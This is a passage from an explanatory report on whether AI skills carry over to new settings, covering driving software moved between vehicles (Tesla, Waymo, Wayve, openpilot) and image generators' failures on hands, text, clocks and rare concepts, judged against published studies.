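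*Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) reports that Tesla claims the new encoder improved its "critical intervention rate" 25-fold, but hasn't defined a critical intervention or said what the comparison was. Tesla also counts about 6.0 million miles per major collision with FSD engaged, compared with 660,000 for the average American driver and about 2.0 million for people driving Teslas with the safety features on. FSD's advantage is therefore about ninefold over the average driver, but only threefold over people driving Teslas with those features on. Nobody outside Tesla has audited these figures.

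Even accurate fleet-wide figures could hide a failure in one vehicle. If Cybertrucks drove 2% of the fleet's miles and crashed five times as often per mile as the other cars, the fleet's crash rate would be only 8% higher than the other cars' rate. Separate rates for each model on similar roads would be much more informative.

### Waymo's move from the Jaguar to the Ojai

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs driverless taxis. Most have been Jaguar I-Pace cars with Waymo's fifth-generation sensors and software. The Chinese manufacturer Zeekr builds Waymo's next vehicle, a van-like taxi called the Ojai, which introduced the sixth-generation system.

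| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2021 | Waymo and Zeekr announce their partnership |
| August 2024 | Waymo presents the sixth-generation system |
| 21 November 2025 | California's Department of Motor Vehicles approves driverless service with the Ojai |
| 28 January 2026 | Waymo asks the state's Public Utilities Commission to approve its passenger safety plan |
| February 2026 | Waymo announces driverless operation with the new system, initially for employees and their guests |
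| Late May 2026 | Waymo announces free rides for selected members of the public |
| 14 August 2026 | The commission approves the plan |
| 19 August 2026 | The Ojai is open to all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles |

Bloomberg's *Waymo to Deploy Robotaxi Built With Zeekr to Expand Public Rides* (2026) gives the partnership date, and Washenko's *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities* (2026) reports the full opening.

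Waymo says the Ojai is only 1% larger than the I-Pace, but it has 13 cameras instead of 29, according to Los Angeles Times' *Waymo launches services with cheaper robotaxis in Los Angeles* (2026). The newspaper counts five lidars, while Waymo (2024) listed four. The new cameras also have a higher resolution. A network trained only on I-Pace recordings would therefore receive very different input in the Ojai, even on a street it had driven many times in the I-Pace.

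Waymo built on its earlier work when it moved its driving software to the Ojai van. It wrote in 2024 that its models learn from data that all its vehicles collect, including those with older sensors, and that this "drastically reduces" the miles needed for training and validation. It expected to reach driverless operation in about half the time, presumably compared with the previous generation. Waymo (2026) describes rearranging the sensors and generalising the AI for each type of vehicle. These are the company's own claims, and it gave no figures for how much new data the Ojai needed or how well the older models drove with the new sensors before further training. It also didn't describe how it tuned the van's steering and brakes.

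Waymo gave more detail about testing. Engineers tested individual components, then the complete system on closed courses, in simulation and on public roads. By August 2024, the new sensors had covered thousands of real miles and millions of simulated ones. Employees then rode in driverless Ojais for months before the public did, according to Waymo's *Same Driver, new vehicle* (2026). A careful company would take these steps even if its old software transferred perfectly, because it couldn't know that without testing.

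Much of the wait in 2026 was regulatory. Waymo filed its passenger safety plan 68 days after getting approval from the motor vehicle department, which judges whether a vehicle can drive safely. The review of that plan took another 198 days. In California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), the commission's staff say they asked for more information about children riding alone and about riders' safety during major service disruptions, neither of which concerns how the Ojai drives. The filing also covered new territory, including San Diego, so the new vehicle can't explain the whole review time.

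The permit doesn't fully explain the timing, because Waymo opened the Ojai to everyone in Phoenix at about the same time, and California's regulators have no authority in Arizona. Waymo may have wanted more feedback first, or more vehicles, since it had only about 100 Ojais at launch.

According to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), California lets the company operate both vehicles on the same types of road, at the same speeds and in the same weather. This approval doesn't show that the two vehicles drive equally well. Comparing their crash rates wouldn't isolate the effect of the new body either, because the Ojai also has new sensors and new software. A comparison between the Ojai and the Hyundai IONIQ 5 should eventually do this better, because both use the sixth-generation system. Waymo has begun testing the IONIQ 5 with a specialist on board.

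### Wayve's car and van

Wayve, a British company, develops driving software for other companies' vehicles. Brook-Jones reported in *Wayve enables autonomous driving across multiple vehicle types with single AI* (2022) that one Wayve model could drive both a passenger car and a van. Payne reported in *Wayve AI crosses vehicle types* (2022) that the model had moved from the car to the van without retraining.

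Wayve's account of the project seems to contradict this. Self Driving Cars 360's outline of the company's video lists sections on simulation training, fitting the model to the vehicle and the value of "targeted data". If some of that data came from the van, the model was trained on van data and the transfer was not zero-shot. The result would still be useful, since a small amount of van data might have been enough, but its value as evidence depends on how many hours Wayve collected.

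News reports usually quote a figure of 500 hours, which is for a move to a new country rather than a new vehicle. In March 2025, Wayve said that its model approached its British level of performance on American roads after 500 hours of additional American data, according to Automotive World. At an average of 30 kilometres an hour, that is about 15,000 kilometres, roughly a year's driving for one motorist. EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* adds that the model passed more of its tests as the American data grew from 10 hours to 500. The same measurements for a new van, starting from zero hours of data from that van, would come close to answering the question the 2022 demonstration left open.

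More recent claims have the same limitation. Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, an investor in Wayve, says the company has driven in more than 500 cities without fine-tuning for each one. The model had trained on data from many kinds of vehicle, but the investor doesn't say whether any of the test vehicles were new to it. In *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, a podcast interview with Wayve's chief executive, the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital says Wayve adapts to new vehicles and cities in weeks. The firm doesn't give separate times for retraining, control tuning and safety tests.

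### One driving model in hundreds of cars

Openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software from the American company comma.ai, is the clearest public example of separating the driving model from the controls. Owners mount a small device with its own cameras behind the windscreen and connect it to the car. Every car therefore has the same cameras, differing only in height and angle, and uses the same network to plan its path.

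Cars respond differently to the software's commands. On most of them, openpilot controls steering torque, the turning force applied to the steering. The sideways acceleration this produces depends on the car, its speed and the slope of the road. To help model this relationship, comma.ai published *commaSteeringControl*, a dataset from about 12,500 hours of driving in hundreds of car models.

At a speed *v*, a bend of radius *R* requires a sideways acceleration of

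*a* = *v*² / *R*

At 20 metres per second, a bend with a radius of 200 metres requires a lateral acceleration of 2 m/s². Suppose that, ignoring friction, full steering torque produces 4 m/s² in one car and 2.5 m/s² in another. The first car needs half of its available torque to follow the bend, while the second needs 80%. If the second car also receives a command for half, it produces only 1.25 m/s² and follows a curve with a radius of 320 metres. Feedback would correct some of the error, but only after the car had begun to drift off the path.

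Some of this tuning happens automatically while the car drives. Documentation for an offshoot of openpilot, hosted on Mintlify, describes how the software learns each car's friction and response to steering torque. Its listed fixes for poor steering include reducing the friction setting by 0.01 or 0.02 and checking the tyre pressure, but not retraining the network.

This supports the encoding and design explanation of failed transfer, because the same learned model can be useful in many cars once the controller suits each one. It doesn't show that a model trained on one car would transfer to others, since comma.ai trains its model on recordings from its users' many cars. A person also supervises openpilot, and cars that it can't control well may never be added to its list of supported cars. Support for a new car can also be delayed because nobody has worked out how to send commands to it,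 which is unrelated to what the network has learned.

### One vehicle at a time or many together

Ali writes that Tesla has to fine-tune FSD further for the Cybertruck, while Wayve trains one model on data from many vehicles. Their businesses probably explain much of the difference. Tesla designs its own cars, sells only a few models and can choose similar cameras for most of them. It can train mainly for the cars that most customers own, then adapt the software to an unusual one. This also lets it test one model at a time. In addition, an older computer may not have room for a network that handles every vehicle.

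Wayve can't choose its customers' cars, and a separate model for each would multiply its costs. Joint training also lets data from one vehicle improve driving in others, and it reduces the risk of forgetting, which occurred in KataGo's 9x9 network after months of specialised training. But each new version could change how every vehicle drives, so the company may have to test them all again. Waabi, which also wants one system for many vehicles, acknowledges that new vehicles have historically required extensive engineering, data collection, retraining and validation.

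Tesla's shared encoder suggests that the two approaches are converging. A company can use data from every vehicle to train the part that interprets images and still adapt the planner or controller to each one. No published comparison shows which approach better preserves the software's driving skill in a new vehicle.

### Evidence that would show a failure to transfer

A company could test this by running the same version of its software in the old and new vehicles, on the same routes and with trained drivers ready to take over. If drivers had to intervene much more often in the new vehicle, engineers could retune the controller and repeat the test to see how much of the problem the controller had caused. They could then fine-tune the network on known amounts of data from the new vehicle. Comparing the result with a network trained mainly for that vehicle would let them estimate the transfer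 gap.

The test would need a lot of driving. If drivers intervene once every 1,000 miles in the old car and twice as often in the new one, 10,000 miles in each would produce about 10 and 20 interventions, a difference that could still be due to chance. After 40,000 miles in each, the counts would be about 40 and 80, a difference much harder to attribute to chance. Tesla's and Waymo's cars drive far more than this, and the companies probably already have much of the necessary data.

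## Image generators that succeed on some subjects and fail on others

Testing an image generator on a new subject takes a one-sentence prompt and a few seconds, which is much easier than testing driving software in a new vehicle. The network also stays the same, so researchers can compare one system's skill across hundreds of subjects. Scoring the pictures is harder, because a picture has no result as clear as a lost game or a collision.

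### Generators for one subject and for many

StyleGAN, which the chip company Nvidia introduced in 2018, became famous for realistic portraits of people who don't exist. It trains two networks together. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture, the discriminator tries to tell these pictures from real photographs, and each improves in response to the other. If all the photographs show faces, the generator learns to turn every list of numbers into a face. It has no input for the subject, so a user can't ask it for a car, and it never learned to draw one.

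A text-to-image diffusion model learns to remove noise. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, give the standard formula for adding noise to a training picture *x*₀:

*x*ₜ = √*ᾱ*ₜ *x*₀ + √(1 − *ᾱ*ₜ) *ε*

Here *ε* is random noise, and *ᾱ*ₜ falls from 1 to nearly 0 over about a thousand steps, until only noise remains. The network receives the noisy picture, the step number and an encoded caption, and learns to predict *ε*. To make a picture, the program starts with pure noise and repeatedly removes some of the predicted noise, using the user's description as the caption.

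The captions cover a huge range of subjects, and the network uses the same weights for all of them. A request for an unfamiliar animal therefore still produces a picture, based on whatever the network learned to associate with those words. The picture may show the right animal, something close to it or a different animal. This does not establish how closely such failures follow a subject's rarity in training.

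### Scores for faces and for cats

Nvidia also trained StyleGAN on other subjects, and the published scores were better for faces than for cats. One likely reason is that face photographs for training are usually cropped to put the eyes in about the same place, while cats appear in any pose. Early versions of StyleGAN also did badly on large mixed collections of photographs.

The usual score is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). An image-recognition network converts the generated pictures and a set of real ones into lists of features, and the FID compares the two sets:

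FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

The μ terms are the average features, and the Σ terms describe how the features vary together. A lower FID is better. FID measures the distance of a cat generator's images from cat photographs and of a face generator's images from face photographs, so a five-point gap does not necessarily mean the same thing for both.

FID also depends on the number of pictures, because small samples push the estimate up. *Do I look like a "cat.n.01" to you?* (Moskvoretskii, Lobanova and colleagues, 2025) tested generators on 3,370 concepts. Stable Diffusion 1.5 had an FID of 59 on the whole set but between 125 and 192 on four subsets of 170 to 828 concepts, although its skill had not changed.

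Diffusion models have since replaced designs like StyleGAN for most purposes, so the more useful comparisons now involve one model drawing many subjects.

### Hands and lettering

Hands were an early weakness of these models and remain one. According to *HandEval* (2025), extra, missing and distorted fingers were still frequent even in advanced generators, partly because hands are complex and usually fill only a small part of the picture. *ArtifactLens* (2026) compares five collections of labelled faults in generated images. A hand fault was the most common label in all five, with shares from 24% to 63%. These shares don't measure how often a 2026 model gets a hand wrong.

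Fu and colleagues collected 5,050 photographs, each showing a hand with exactly five fingers, and trained diffusion models on them. The models still drew some hands with six fingers, so a shortage of clear hands in the training data is probably not the only problem. Increasing the number of denoising steps from 25 to 100 often failed to help with hands, although it did help with simpler pictures.

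A model trained on 30,000 pictures of plain white shapes made the same kind of error. No training picture contained more than one pentagon, yet the model sometimes drew two. Rarity can't explain these errors, since every training picture obeyed the rule. The models learned only an approximation of the rule, much as KataGo did with the safety of groups. The collection of hand pictures was small, though, and Fu and colleagues report that a different training method greatly reduced the errors, so the errors may not be inherent to diffusion.

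Lettering has improved more clearly. *Evaluating Reasoning Fidelity in Visual Text Generation* (2026) reports that two older models, SDXL and TextDiffuser2, often produced unrecognisable characters or fragments when prompted to reproduce 64 words. The stronger models selected for further tests generally wrote clear text, though the reasoning in that text was sometimes wrong.

Recent models still make errors. *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* (2026) found that garbled text and distorted geometry were the two most common faults for every model it tested. Across 48 prompts, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image had 16 cases of garbled text, Ideogram 3.0 had 27 and Hunyuan 3.0 had 29.

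### People lying on grass

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 3 Medium in June 2024 and claimed in *Announcing the Open Release of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium* that it succeeded with realistic hands and faces, which had caused trouble for other models. Within days, users were sharing pictures of badly distorted people, as PetaPixel reported in *Stable Diffusion 3 AI Makes Eldritch Body Horror Abominations* (2024). The best-known pictures showed women lying on grass.

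Some users blamed Stability AI for filtering adult content out of the training data, according to 404 Media's *Stable Diffusion 3's Disastrous Launch Could Change the AI Landscape Forever*. This is plausible because a strict filter could also remove many harmless pictures of people lying down, but Techzine called it speculation and Stability AI did not confirm it. The company's *License Update* attributed the problems mainly to "body poses and words that were too rarely seen in the training set". A filter could have made those poses rare, but the update doesn't mention one.

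The company also wrote that the model outperformed the older SDXL in most cases in its own tests before release. A model can improve on average and still fail badly on one pose, especially if few of the test prompts involve that pose.

Stability AI announced Stable Diffusion 3.5 in October 2024 with a picture of a woman lying on grass, according to PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Can Generate Pictures of Women Lying Down on Grass* (2024). The picture shows that the model could draw the scene at least once, but measuring its failure rate would require many unselected pictures.

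### Clocks at ten past ten

Clocks are easier to score, because the angles of the hands are either right or wrong. Advertisers usually photograph watches at 10:10, and image generators tend to draw that time too. For *It's Always 10:10*, Cazzaniga (2026) asked 52 models for pictures of three identical clocks. When the prompt gave no time, all three clocks showed 10:10 in 67% of the pictures.

Cazzaniga then asked 20 current models for clocks showing 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. All three were right in 34% of pictures when the prompt gave the times in digits, and in 30% when it described where each hand should point. When Cazzaniga added a simple drawing of the three dials to the description, the share rose to 75%. In a repeat test of 12 of the models on a second platform, the shares were 54%, 50% and 81%. The first two were higher mostly because of which models that platform offered.

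| Model | Dials at 10:10 with no time requested | Pictures fully right, digits | Pictures fully right, words | Pictures fully right, words and drawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 2.5 Sunburst | 4 of 27 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Seedream 5 Pro | 24 of 27 | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| MAI Image 2.5 | 27 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Ideogram 4.5 | 6 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
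| Nano Banana Pro | 24 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Krea 2 | 21 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

The averages don't show how sharply the models differ. With digits, 43% of individual dials were right. If errors were independent, all three dials would be right in only about 8% of pictures, but they were right in 34%, because some models nearly always succeed and others nearly always fail.

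A strong tendency to draw 10:10 also doesn't prevent a model from drawing other times. Seedream 5 Pro drew 10:10 on almost every dial when the prompt didn't specify a time, yet it drew the requested time whenever the prompt gave it in digits. Ideogram 4.5 rarely defaulted to 10:10 but still got no picture fully right without the drawing.

MAI Image 2.5 went from no correct pictures to nine out of nine when given the drawing, so it could already render clock hands at angles other than 10:10. It seems to have had trouble turning a written time into those angles, which fits the encoding explanation. In six pictures from an earlier trial, models printed the requested time on the dial but left the hands at 10:10. The drawing may also have helped because some models copied its plain style, and a plainer dial may be easier to draw or read.

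AI models read the clocks without knowing the requested times. In Cazzaniga's main study, two readers agreed on 96% of dials, but they could have made some of the same errors, and people had not yet checked a random sample of the matching readings. Each image generator's results on the main platform also come from only nine pictures per condition.

Older models did worse on a stricter test. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues, 2026) counted a clock as correct only if both hands were within 6 degrees of the requested position. Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux.1 each succeeded less than 1% of the time. Placing the hands at random would meet this standard about once in 900 tries.

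Güzelant and colleagues then trained small additions to Stable Diffusion 2.1 on clocks showing times from the whole 12-hour cycle. They gave the model each hand's angle θ as sin θ and cos θ, so that 359 degrees and 1 degree are close together. Accuracy rose to between 63% and 78%, depending on who or what read the clocks. The training changed both the data and the encoding, so the overall improvement is consistent with both the coverage explanation and the encoding one.

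### Glasses that will not fill

Image generators also have well-known difficulty drawing full wine glasses. People usually pour wine well below the rim, so most photographs probably show glasses that way. Cazzaniga mentions the problem as a similar default and cites a 2025 project that fine-tuned Stable Diffusion to draw full glasses. *Improving Physical Object State Representation in Text-to-Image Generative Systems* (2025) gives examples of commercial models failing on prompts about an object's state. Its prompts include a glass filled with orange juice and a full bottle of water. These examples show that the failure occurs, but a success rate for wine glasses would require a count like the one for clocks.

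The closest measured case is a request for part of a round object, such as three eighths of a pizza. Güzelant and colleagues found that existing models often drew the whole object or an ordinary slice, and came within the allowed error only about 20% of the time. After training on 32 kinds of object, their version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 succeeded 89.5% of the time. It also succeeded 88.8% of the time on kinds it had not trained on, so what it learned about fractions evidently carried over to new kinds.

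### Specific things drawn as general ones

Moskvoretskii and colleagues took their concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific, with "husky" listed as a kind of working dog, for example. They tested 11 openly available generators, released between 2022 and 2024, and compared their images with the top image from a Wikimedia Commons search.

The generators had the most trouble near the specific end of the hierarchy, where they tended to draw the parent category without the features that set the requested thing apart. Asked for a particular cheese, a model might draw a generic one. Kandinsky 3 drew monsters for some rare animal names, while Openjourney and Stable Diffusion 1.5 filled some gaps with playing cards. The paper illustrates these errors but doesn't report how often they occurred.

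The error analysis used prompts without definitions, and some of the words were obscure or ambiguous. "Holder" could mean a person or an object, and few people know that "rima" means a kind of opening. In a separate comparison, human judges found that most generators did better when the prompt included a definition. Some failures therefore came from the wording of the prompt, even though the model could draw the thing described. A fair test of drawing skill would include a description of the animal as well as its name.

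*WISE* (2025) reports similar substitutions when prompts require some knowledge. Models asked for a plant commonly given on Mother's Day might draw generic flowers instead of the expected carnation. For galvanised steel in the early stages of corrosion, they often drew red rust instead of the white deposits that the zinc coating produces. Rewriting the prompts didn't fully solve these problems, so a lack of detail in the prompts can't be the whole explanation.

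### Does the best model depend on the subject?

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also asked four people to choose between pairs of pictures, and used their choices to calculate Elo ratings for each group of concepts. The table compares everyday concepts and their immediate subtypes with more specific words drawn at random from WordNet. The prompts included definitions.

| Source of the picture | Rating on everyday concepts | Place out of 12 | Rating on specific concepts | Place out of 12 |
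|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFloyd IF | 1056 | 1st | 956 | 9th |
| Playground v2 | 1055 | 2nd | 1078 | 3rd |
| FLUX | 1050 | 3rd | 1088 | 1st |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 1033 | 5th | 1002 | 7th |
| PixArt-Sigma | 990 | 8th | 1082 | 2nd |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 900 | 12th | 889 | 11th |

Some models clearly changed rank. DeepFloyd fell from first to ninth and PixArt rose from eighth to second, and for both models the 95% confidence intervals of the two ratings don't overlap. The top few models on everyday concepts have ratings too close to rank reliably. Ratings from the two groups aren't on the same scale, so only changes in rank are meaningful.

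Newer models show a similar pattern on clocks and lettering. Gemini 3 Pro Image, which Google also calls Nano Banana Pro, made fewer lettering errors than Ideogram 3.0 or Hunyuan 3.0. On clocks, it got one of nine pictures right even with the drawing, while a later Ideogram model got seven right. Someone who needs labelled diagrams could reasonably choose a different model from someone who needs watch advertisements.

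An automatic score lets researchers compare models on far more subjects. In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 1.17 million human choices between pictures and used it to score generators in 12 categories. The generator Kolors scored 11.79 for characters and 9.87 for design. The gap doesn't show that Kolors is better at characters. The network learned from pairs of pictures for the same prompt, so its scores for characters and design need not be on the same scale. Comparing different generators within one category avoids this problem.

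Ma and colleagues also built a system that tries several generators on each prompt and continues with the one that scores best. This approach is useful mainly when different generators do best on different prompts.

### What votes and automatic scores miss

A vote between two pictures records which one people prefer, even when both are wrong. If a prompt asks for a clock showing 2:35 and two generators both draw 10:10, the more attractive clock may still win. Annotators for HPSv3 judged beauty, fit to the prompt and overall coherence together, so a single vote can't show which of these decided the choice.

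FLUX came first in the human votes that Moskvoretskii and colleagues collected, but it did badly on their measure of how specific a picture is:

specificity = similarity to the requested concept / average similarity to its siblings

A picture of a husky should match "husky" better than it matches other working dogs. On a measure of this, FLUX averaged 1.17, lower than every other generator, while the unpopular Stable Diffusion 1.5 averaged 1.23. People may have preferred good-looking pictures that were slightly too general. But the measure relies on CLIP, a network that matches text with images, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues warn that CLIP may not recognize some of the rarer concepts.

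Automatic scores can also miss obvious faults, such as a sixth finger, which changes very little of a picture. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium had the highest Inception Score in the same benchmark, months after its distorted people became notorious. That score is higher when pictures are varied and an image-recognition network can classify them confidently, but it doesn't measure whether the anatomy is right. Fu and colleagues found that FID was only weakly related to how often models drew the wrong number of things, though it tracked other visible failures.

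An AI judge can be useful for ranking image generators and still be a poor guide to whether a particular hand is right. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (2025), agreement between GPT-4o and people was 0.15 for anatomy and 0.18 overall, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that GPT-4 strongly favoured whichever picture came first, and that its individual choices didn't correlate with people's. Its ranking of the generators still closely matched people's ranking, probably because the bias affected every generator about equally.

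Checking for each kind of fault separately avoids some of these problems. In *FineGRAIN* (2025), people graded five diffusion models on 27 failure modes, grading short and long text separately, so that a model that made beautiful pictures would not get credit for unreadable signs.

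## Rare subjects or rare combinations: what predicts an image generator's failures

An image generator may fail on a subject because its training data contained too few pictures of it. If so, the number of pictures of each subject should predict which ones the generator gets wrong. But the cause may also be the captions, how the model reads a prompt, or how it combines parts that it can draw separately.

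### How much data each gain needs

In 2024, Udandarao and colleagues made the best-known attempt at such a count, in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*. They collected about 4,000 concepts from common tests of image models and searched five public training sets for them. A training picture counted only if its caption named the concept and an image-tagging network also found it in the picture. They compared the counts with the performance of 34 models, some of which classify or retrieve pictures and some of which generate them. Performance rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the count *n*:

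score = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *n*

To gain *g* points, a model therefore needs 10^(*g*/*b*) times as many pictures of the concept, where *b* is the gain from a tenfold increase. If *b* is 10 points, a concept with 100 pictures needs 900 more to gain 10 points, 9,000 more to gain the next 10, and 90,000 more to gain the 10 after that. If developers enlarge the whole dataset without changing its mix, they need ten times as many pictures of everything for each 10-point gain.

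The benefit of extra pictures also depends heavily on how many a subject already has. By the same formula, a thousand more pictures would add about 10 points for a subject that had 100, but only about 0.004 points for one that had a million. If the relation is causal, adding pictures of known weak subjects should achieve the same gain with far fewer pictures than adding more of everything.

The relation is an average over many concepts, so individual subjects can lie far from the line. Udandarao and colleagues also scored generated pictures mostly with automatic measures, which may work better for common subjects.

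### Dumplings, bridges and frescoes

In *CuRe*, Rege, Nie and colleagues (2025) used human judges instead. They chose 300 cultural artefacts from 64 countries, 50 in each of six categories, and had three generators draw each one from its name alone. Three people from the artefact's country then rated, from 1 to 5, how likely each picture was to show that artefact.

The training data of Stable Diffusion 1.5 are public, so Rege and colleagues could count how many captions contained each name. The table gives the rank correlation between counts and ratings, which is 1 when the artefacts rank in the same order on both and 0 when the two rankings are unrelated.

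| Category | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | FLUX.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Celebrations | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Fashion | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| People | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Architecture | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Art | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

With 50 artefacts in a category, chance would produce a correlation of 0.28 or more, in either direction, only about 5% of the time. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, frequency clearly helps predict the ratings for food, celebrations and fashion, but not for the other three categories. The developers of the two newer models haven't published their training data, so those models' columns use the older model's counts and are only a rough guide.

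Many of the artefacts in art and architecture are single works or buildings whose names hardly appear in the captions. If one fresco appears twice and another five times, both counts are too small for a model to learn much from, and their order by frequency is close to arbitrary. The low figures for this category therefore don't show that frequency is unimportant there. Detecting an effect would require some works that appear thousands of times.

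The correlation was stronger with an automatic measure of how closely Stable Diffusion 1.5's pictures resembled real photographs. Across the whole collection, its rank correlation with counts was between 0.53 and 0.64, depending on which network measured the resemblance. Noise in the human ratings may explain part of the difference. In the same survey, one rater wrote that a picture of fjords didn't show the Norwegian folk costume it should have, but still gave it full marks for cultural accuracy. Pooling the categories could also raise the correlation, if some kinds of artefact are both more common and easier to draw.

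Some of the failures began with how a generator interpreted the prompt. When asked for banku, a Ghanaian dumpling, it drew a bank. When the prompt added that banku comes from Ghana, it drew a man. It drew something like a dumpling only when the prompt called banku a type of dumpling, and a Ghanaian judge said that the result looked generic. A shortage of pictures could explain why the model seems to have lacked the details that distinguish banku from other dumplings, but the bank looks more like a misreading of the name.

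### Gaps that models share and gaps they don't

Counting names misses anything that captions leave out, such as shadows and backgrounds. Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, searched the pictures themselves. They used an existing network to turn each picture into a list of features. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks those features into many components, only a few of which are active in any one picture. This gave them 32,000 visual concepts that no one had to name in advance.

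They took 10,000 captioned pictures from LAION-5B, a huge collection gathered from the web, and had four generators draw new pictures from the same captions. For each concept, they compared its average strength in the generated pictures, *g*, with its average strength in the real ones, *r*:

*δ* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*g* − *r*)))

A value of 0.5 means the two averages are equal. Bohacek and colleagues call a concept suppressed if *δ* is below 0.1, which means *g* is at least 2.2 lower than *r*, and exaggerated if *δ* is above 0.9. Suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVDs and the white space on documents. Exaggerated ones included palm trees, wooden backgrounds and dark shadows under animals. In all four models, the distribution had a longer tail on the suppressed side.

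Concepts that were rarer in the real pictures tended to have larger gaps, which supports the rarity explanation. But Bohacek and colleagues plot this relation without giving a coefficient, and they measured frequency in their 10,000 pictures, a tiny sample of the training data. The average for a concept that appears in five of those pictures is based on very few examples, so chance could explain some of the largest gaps.

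Differences between models suggest that a concept's rarity in the training data doesn't fully determine whether an image generator fails on it. Bohacek and colleagues describe Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky as all trained on LAION-5B, so if rarity in that collection determined the failures, the four should fail on much the same concepts. The two Stable Diffusion models did have similar gaps, with a correlation of 0.82. But Stable Diffusion 1.5's correlation was only 0.41 with PixArt and 0.46 with Kandinsky, so its gaps account for about a fifth of the variation in theirs. Kandinsky, for example, left out a pan that the other three drew. The models may have trained on different parts of the collection or with different captions, which would weaken this argument, but their designs and training methods probably matter too.

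Rarity also doesn't easily explain the failures with white space. Blank paper must be common in pictures of documents, yet every model suppressed it. Bohacek and colleagues suggest that the cause could be the models' design or a bias in the data.

Later training can also change the gaps. Bohacek and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a version further trained on which pictures people prefer. The concepts in the second version's pictures were closer to those in the real pictures, although both versions had the same original training data.

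### What a model draws by default and what it can draw

A generator that always draws wooden tables when the prompt doesn't specify a material may still be able to draw a glass one when asked. *DIMCIM* (Teotia, Ross and colleagues, 2025) measured generators' default choices separately from their ability to draw a requested attribute, using 30 everyday objects and 494 attributes such as colours, materials and positions. One set of prompts left the attribute open ("a table in a living room"), and another specified it ("a glass table in a living room").

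An AI model judged how well each picture matched each possible attribute. An attribute's score is its average match minus the average match of its alternatives. If a set of pictures has an average match of 0.8 for wood and 0.2 across glass, metal and plastic, its score for wood is 0.6. A high score on open prompts means the image generator tends to draw the attribute by default, while a high score on prompts that request the attribute means the generator can draw it.

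To compare these habits with training data, Teotia and colleagues used a version of an in-house model trained only on CC12M, a public collection of about 12 million captioned pictures. They scored the training pictures of each object in the same way as the model's default pictures, and the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.85. For bowls, for example, ceramic scored high and wood scored low in both sets. The same AI judge scored both, so any bias it had towards particular attributes would have raised the correlation somewhat.

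The figure is much higher than most of the correlations in the cultural survey, but it concerns what models draw by default. Frequency appears to predict this better than it predicts what they are able to draw. The widely used models that Teotia and colleagues tested rarely drew military aircraft or glass tables by default, but could draw both on request.

There were exceptions. Flying birds were fairly common in CC12M, but the model trained on it seldom drew them unless asked. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large drew birds with closed wings by default but struggled when a prompt asked for closed wings. A shortage of training pictures can't be the whole problem, and the model had apparently failed to connect the prompt's wording with what it could already draw.

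A model's ability also depends on how someone runs it. Diffusion models have a guidance setting that controls how strongly the prompt influences each step of image generation. With the same network and training data, raising this setting from 2 to 7.5 increased the in-house model's average score on requested attributes from 0.261 to 0.315 and made its default pictures less varied.

### Why a hairy frog loses its hair

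Frogs and hair are both common in training pictures, but hairy frogs are rare. *RADIANCE* (Ni, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the usual form of an object can override an unusual attribute. A diffusion model settles the broad shapes of a picture first and adds details later. While the picture is still mostly noise, the model relies heavily on what frogs normally look like, and once it has formed a smooth frog, it may be hard to add hair. The unusual attribute can also override the object. When asked for a thorny dolphin, some systems produced a spiky creature that no longer looked like a dolphin.

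An earlier method, Rare-to-Frequent (R2F), changes the prompt while the picture is forming. It replaces a rare phrase with a related common one, then returns to the original words at chosen steps. For example, a request for a hairy frog might start as a request for a hairy animal. The method doesn't check whether the picture is developing as intended.

RADIANCE adds such a check. The generator first makes one reference picture of the object and one of the attribute. At each of 24 steps, the method estimates the finished picture and uses CLIP, the network that matches images with text, to compare it with both references. An add-on called IP-Adapter then lets the reference pictures steer the next step:

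1. If the attribute is fading during roughly the first ten steps, the adapter pushes the picture towards the attribute and away from the object.
2. Otherwise, if the object is fading, it pushes towards the object and away from the attribute.
3. If neither is fading, it does nothing.

The method tries to balance the picture's resemblance to the two references, because maximizing resemblance to both would not work. For a zebra-striped rock, a picture of a zebra standing beside a rock would resemble both references, while a rock with stripes resembles each only moderately.

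Ni and colleagues tested their method on RareBench, which has 40 prompts for each of eight kinds of unusual request. They also tested ELLA, a system that uses a large language model to interpret prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.5. GPT-4o scored the pictures out of 100.

| System | Unusual property | Unusual shape | Relation between objects | All eight kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 55.0 | 38.8 | 24.4 | 33.9 |
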